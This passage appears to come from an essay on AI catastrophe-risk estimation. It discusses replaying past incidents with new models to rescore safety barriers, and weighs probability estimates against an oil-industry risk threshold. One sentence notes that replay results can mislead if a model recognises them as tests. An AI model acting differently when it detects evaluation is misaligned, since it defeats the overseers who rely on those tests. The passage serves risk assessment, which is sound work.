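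A company could catch this by replaying the same past events with each new model, as Anthropic and AISI have done with some of theirs. If the new model gets further in the replays than the old one did, the company has to raise the scores. Replaying events measures the change in several barriers directly and takes much less work than estimating a catastrophe probability. The results can still mislead if a model recognises the replays as tests.

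Some decisions, such as whether to run a system at all, depend on the absolute probability. A rough estimate can be enough if every plausible value is on the same side of the acceptable limit. According to the MIRI essay, the highest single yearly risk that oil and gas companies routinely accept is very roughly a one in 10,000 chance of one death. Every result in the table of worked estimates is at least 30 times that probability, for a far worse outcome. But if the limits on scale fail once in a million times instead of once in 100, the estimate of 0.021 falls to about two in a million, well below the oil industry's figure. Without data on that barrier, an analyst cannot rule out either estimate.
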